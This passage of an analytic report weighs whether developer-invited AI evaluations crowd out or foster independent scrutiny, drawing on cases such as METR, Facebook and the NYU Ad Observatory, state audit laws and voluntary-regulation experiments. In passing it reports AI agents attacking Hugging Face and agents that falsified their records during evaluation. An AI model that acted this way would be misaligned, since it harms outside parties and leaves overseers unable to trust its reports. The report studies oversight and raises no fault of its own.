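| Hugging Face investigation | METR proposed it and OpenAI agreed | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, six days on site | METR, plus free use of models | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | A senator cited it when opening an inquiry |
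| Embedded evaluators | Developers and evaluators | Negotiated | From selected data to nearly an employee's access | Donors, or the developer | Mostly evaluators, after redactions | A public estimate of Anthropic's acceleration |
| Illinois audits | State legislature | Developer picks the auditor; the law sets the scope | Necessary documents | Developer | Developer must publish but may redact | Nothing until 2028 |
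| *Gender Shades* | Researchers | Researchers | Black-box | No fee from the companies | Researchers | New versions with fewer errors |
| Facebook's approved research | Academics and Facebook | Mostly academics | Data that Facebook prepared or held | Facebook, for the election studies | Academics | Papers, some based on faulty data |
| NYU's Ad Observatory | Researchers | Researchers | Adverts that volunteers saw | No fee from Facebook | Researchers | Facebook closed the team's accounts |

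Most of the cases fall into two groups. In the first five rows, outsiders often saw things that no customer sees, but the developer had a say in who came in, how long they stayed or what they could publish. In *Gender Shades* and the Ad Observatory, the researchers had no better access than an ordinary user but controlled almost everything else. No case gave outsiders deep access and the freedom to choose their questions and publish their findings. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

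Two cases fit neither group. The Illinois legislature decided to require audits but left developers to hire the auditors. The academics Facebook approved could publish what they liked, but Facebook held the data.

### What would count as displacement

The test is whether growth in developer-controlled participation reduces independent scrutiny, increases it or leaves it unchanged, compared with what would have happened otherwise. This is hard to judge because a count of published studies doesn't show how many there would have been without that growth. Suppose researchers publish 20 uninvited studies of a company's models one year and 30 the next, after the company launches an access programme. The programme crowded out 15 studies if researchers would otherwise have published 45, but led to 10 extra if they would otherwise have published 20 again.

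Uninvited work has continued. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments of AI still relied on public information and products that anyone can use. But that doesn't show how many more such assessments there would have been without invited evaluation, or whether the best evaluators had moved on to other work.

### Scarce experts and money

Few people can do this work. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). It has committed six people to Anthropic and plans two assessments at OpenAI. While staff are working on these projects, they can't test models from companies that never invited METR, as METR has done with DeepSeek and Qwen.

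Short notice adds to the problem. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a pre-release test. An organisation that accepts such invitations must either keep staff free or take them off other work.

The best reply to the displacement argument is that the supply of money and people isn't fixed. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. If the whole field is growing this fast, invited work can expand without taking money or people from uninvited work.

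The two METR figures aren't directly comparable, because donors can pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, more than all the contributions METR reported for that year. If the $71 million covers three years, it comes to about $24 million a year, which is less than double the 2024 figure but still a large increase for a small nonprofit.

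The new commitments amount to more than $1.4 million for each member of METR's staff, which suggests that hiring now limits METR more than money does, although computing power is also expensive. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits donors and strong interest from candidates for its recent hires, some of them from top PhD programmes. Whether such hiring displaces other outside scrutiny depends on what the recruits would have done instead. Hiring a researcher who would have joined OpenAI adds to outside scrutiny, but hiring one who would have criticised OpenAI from a university might not.

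The field also makes little use of some capable people. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power. Developers could bring in many more evaluators by giving them computing credits, but they could also withdraw those credits at any time. The paper therefore argues that wider access can increase both participation and dependence.

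The shortage of experts probably causes invited work to crowd out some uninvited work in the short run, especially in the weeks before a big release. But there is no documented example of an evaluator dropping an uninvited project to accept an invitation.

### Softer findings

An evaluator can also keep working but become less critical. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argued that recent advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power controlled by a few large companies, and that this control gives the companies influence over academics who want to study them. Whittaker compared this to the Cold War, when the American military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. Adan and colleagues call the problem structural capture, meaning that researchers who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even if nobody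 censors them.

Whittaker's argument is historical and doesn't measure how much today's evaluators hold back. Some evaluators have described the pressure they face. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of products encourage a "cordial relationship" with AI companies. It also shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of the developers' staff, and some people on the project the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with company employees. METR says it has autonomy over its research methods, and NPR reports that METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

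Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays for the embedded work that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, does at the company. Another part of Accenture has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic has said that the field has no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

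Employees may also soften what they tell an evaluator. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists staff self-censorship among the main limits of such reviews. After OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. An evaluator with complete editorial freedom could still publish an overly reassuring report if the people who knew about a problem kept quiet.

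The best causal evidence that dependence changes auditors' findings comes from Gujarat, where pollution auditors became far more truthful once the factories they audited stopped choosing and paying them. METR depends on developers for access rather than fees, so the effect may be smaller in its case.

But invited evaluators have also published results that embarrassed their hosts. METR and Redwood Research did so after the Hugging Face attack. SecureBio disclosed that it had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. AEF-1 says independent evaluations often need at least 20. An organisation that cared only about keeping its access would have left out the lost day. This evidence is one-sided, because readers see the criticisms that evaluators published and not the ones they dropped.

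METR seems likely to have softened its *Frontier Risk Report* somewhat, since it says it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. It is less clear whether such cuts displace independent scrutiny, which happens only if the evaluator would otherwise have published something more useful. Without internal access, METR could have written whatever it liked about Anthropic's rate of progress, but it would have had much less to say. A cautious report based on internal data can still be more informative than a blunt one based on public benchmarks.

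### Approved access as a reason to refuse

Facebook is the clearest example of a company citing invited work when it refuses other access. It pointed to its approved dataset when it shut out the NYU team.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make a reasonable version of a similar argument about AI in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accept that publishing a model's weights helps outsiders examine it. But anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the safeguards or train the model to do something dangerous, and the developer can't undo the release. For some future models, they recommend that developers keep the weights private and give researchers and auditors controlled access.

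That would be a good trade if the controlled access were deep enough. An approved researcher who could fine-tune the model and study its internals would lose little, but one who got only some free credits would lose a lot. The public would also lose the work of everyone the developer turned away. Seger and colleagues recognised that developers might not voluntarily adopt good rules on sharing models and said governments would need to enforce them.

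OpenAI was already running invited red-teaming and an access programme when it released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, so invited work doesn't have to come at the expense of openness. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen without explanation, so his suspension can't be attributed to approved access. The Facebook precedent makes it plausible that approved access could displace uninvited work in AI, but there is little evidence that this has already happened.

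### Voluntary schemes and the demand for law

A company that regulates itself may persuade people that a law is unnecessary. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how this works in environmental policy. A firm makes real improvements before the political fight begins, which changes the starting point for bargaining. This tactic is subtler than hiring lobbyists or making campaign contributions.

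Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled the same idea as a game over time between firms, activists and a regulator. Without a regulator, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the firm, because activists will keep up a costly boycott to make it regulate itself. With a regulator, the firm regulates itself to prevent a law, and activists boycott to make a law more likely.

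Suppose a law would cost an industry *L*, and a voluntary scheme costing *S* would reduce the chance of that law from *p* to *q*. For the firms, the scheme pays for itself if *S* < (*p* − *q*)*L*. This leaves out any overlap between the two costs. Overlap would make the scheme more attractive, because a company that later faced the law would already have done some of the work.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary schemes reduce the demand for law in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. According to Malhotra's (2019) summary for general readers, the researchers first asked how much participants supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary scheme and asked again. Some schemes were shallow (containers with 30%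 recycled content) and others were deep (70%), and either half or all of the companies in the industry took part.

Even modest voluntary schemes made all three groups less likely to want stricter laws. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they did. In simulations, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases with no voluntary scheme, 16% when every company joined a shallow scheme, and 4% when every company joined a deep one. The effect was slight when only some companies joined.

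These percentages show why a shallow scheme could appeal to an industry, though they don't measure how many people changed their minds. A small shift in opinion can decide many contests if the two sides are evenly matched. On the simulated figures, a shallow scheme would pay for itself at any cost up to 52% of the law's cost (0.68 − 0.16). Making it deep would be worth at most another 12% of the law's cost. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may work, and that outside bodies should therefore monitor what companies actually do.

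The White House accord of September 2026 looks broad but shallow. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed it, so it covers most of the leading American AI companies, but it lets each one decide what outside evaluation involves.

The best reply to the experiments comes from two later preregistered ones, reported in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the American population. In one, the researchers told some participants about Coca-Cola's promises to reduce plastic waste and asked everyone about laws requiring deposits on bottles. The promises had no statistically significant effect on support for the laws. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but no better at persuading people for or against such laws.

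The other experiment was about insecticides that harm bees, a subject chosen because opinions on it might be easy to change. Participants who learned about Walmart's efforts became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about three points out of 100. Learning about the efforts seemed to have two opposing effects. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to fight the rules, which went with more support for them, but they also thought someone was already fixing the problem, which went with less support.

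Kim and colleagues also repeated part of the 2018 work and found no crowding out across the full sample. Among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points. This seriously challenges the original result for ordinary citizens, but *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), which used a national referendum, reported results closer to the 2018 finding. The later American experiments didn't test government officials, whose views may matter most when a law is complicated and few voters follow the details.

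### What is known about AI

The nearest equivalent for AI is a survey experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed people pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which they preferred. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had an advantage of 12 percentage points. Government regulation beat self-regulation by technology companies by only about three points, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. People also gave the less popular options fairly good ratings.

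This doesn't test pre-emption, because nobody told participants that companies had already acted and then measured whether they still wanted a law. But the small gap between government and private regulation suggests that people care more about getting safety than about who provides it, so a convincing voluntary scheme might satisfy many of them without a law. Researchers could test pre-emption directly and cheaply by telling half of a sample about the White House accord and then asking everyone whether they supported yearly independent audits.

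American opinion polls show little sign so far of falling demand for regulation. YouGov's *Americans prefer more regulation of major industries* found in 2024 that support for regulating AI had risen since the previous year. In August 2025, 71% of adults wanted more regulation, according to YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little. Developers were expanding their outside testing during this period, though demand might have risen faster if they hadn't.

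Many Americans also distrust the industry's motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 43% thought the rules AI companies proposed for themselves were mainly for the companies' benefit, while 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. It also found that 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. If a voluntary scheme reduced that support by two points, it would still be 78%.

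If pre-emption is happening in Washington, it is therefore more likely to work through officials than voters. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" in the autumn and signalled that he would leave them alone. But his executive order had already ruled out mandatory licensing in June, three months before the accord. He may have welcomed self-regulation because he didn't want a law in the first place.

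The voluntary promises didn't stop legislation in California. Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both in August. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed, too late to affect the outcome. CNBC reports that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's global affairs, said the company would prefer a federal requirement. A company might support a mild law to avoid a strict one, which would still be pre-emption but wouldn't show up in a count of new laws.

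### How invited work can help other scrutiny grow

Invited work can train people who then test models without an invitation. METR, which started by testing GPT-4 for OpenAI, now also evaluates Chinese models uninvited, and its staff helped write AEF-1. METR might have learned to evaluate models anyway, but without working with a developer, it would have had trouble learning what evaluators need inside one.

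Each invited evaluation also shows what the evaluators lacked. METR's team at OpenAI needed three visits to discover that some agents had falsified their records, which made a strong case for giving investigators more time and fuller logs. SecureBio's disclosure made a similarly strong case for testing before release. Even people who will never be invited can use such facts to judge how much to trust a reassuring report.

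Public promises can also give uninvited researchers something to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score 16 companies on 30 indicators of whether they had kept the promises made from 2023 onwards. Researchers could do this without a developer's permission, but only because the companies had made promises.

Finally, a legislature can more easily require what companies have already shown to be possible. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers built testing and red-teaming programmes well beyond what any law demanded. They also defined safety, judged whether they had achieved it and changed their commitments when they wanted to. Illinois adopted the developers' practice of writing a safety framework and added an outside audit. That audit closely resembles the voluntary reviews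 that *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* discussed the year before.

The resemblance doesn't prove that Illinois copied the idea. The evidence of influence is better for the federal FRONTIER Act, because Fathom proposed licensed verifiers in June 2025 and then helped draft the bill. But that idea came from a policy nonprofit, not from an invited test.

Lawmakers can also copy the weaknesses of existing practice, as Illinois did when it let developers hire their own auditors. Existing practice helps independent scrutiny most when lawmakers treat it as a minimum and change the parts that gave developers too much control.

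### Why growth on both sides proves little

Almost every form of outside participation grew in 2026. METR raised its $71 million between roughly February and August. In July, Illinois enacted its audit law and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, and METR began its investigation at the end of the month. The pledges to embed evaluators came in September, along with the accord and the California laws. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their terms in October and November.

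Given this order, the September pledges can't have caused the Illinois law, and they probably didn't cause METR's new funding, although donors may have expected demand for its work to rise. The funding may have made the pledges easier to carry out, since METR could work at Anthropic without charging.

But the order of events can't show that one kind of scrutiny made the other grow. More capable models would have made donors more generous, legislators more active and developers more willing to accept help, even if none of these groups had influenced the others. Developers may also have invited evaluators because they saw laws coming. Invitations and laws would then have increased together, even as the invitations made the laws weaker than they would otherwise have been.

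A better test would need a comparison group. Anthropic's 2024 bounty can't provide one, because the company chose participants partly for their experience, so the people it turned down already differed from those it accepted. If a developer chose by lottery from all qualified applicants, researchers could follow both groups for two years and count what each published, including criticism of the developer. The comparison would show whether joining a programme changes what individuals do afterwards. That would be much better evidence than a year in which every measure rose, though it wouldn't show how the programme affects lawmakers.

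### Which way each case points

Facebook is the strongest case for crowding out, and I consider it moderate evidence. The company linked its refusal to the approved data, but it also had other reasons to close the NYU accounts.

The Hugging Face investigation is the strongest case for crowding in, also at a moderate level. Senator Hawley's inquiry, which cited the investigation's report, went beyond the questions OpenAI had let the investigators ask. But he might have opened the inquiry anyway, because the attack was already public.

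METR's testing before release is weak evidence that one form of participation encourages another, since it produced skills and standards that evaluators now use elsewhere. The evidence from government institutes is weaker still. Their agreements gave the public some information it wouldn't otherwise have had, but the GPT-5.5 dispute led to criticism rather than to new powers for AISI.

Embedded evaluation could displace other forms of outside participation or encourage them. It takes up a noticeable share of a small workforce and gives evaluators more reason to stay on good terms with developers. But it has also shown outsiders what they can learn with real access. The arrangements are only a few months old, so I would put very little weight on them as evidence for either effect.

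The bounties provide weak evidence both for and against displacement. OpenAI's Kaggle contest rewarded people for sharing tools that anyone could use later. Under the private bounties, even fixed jailbreaks stay secret, so other researchers can't build on them. OpenAI's invited red-teaming provides even weaker evidence, because members of its network remain free to do other research and nobody has measured whether they do less of it.

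The new state laws are weak evidence of crowding in and somewhat better evidence against the idea that voluntary schemes always stop legislation. The federal evidence points slightly the other way, since an administration that praises self-policing has little reason to require audits. *Gender Shades* shows that researchers could get results without an invitation, but it supports neither side because it doesn't compare a time when the companies had large programmes for outsiders with a time when they didn't.
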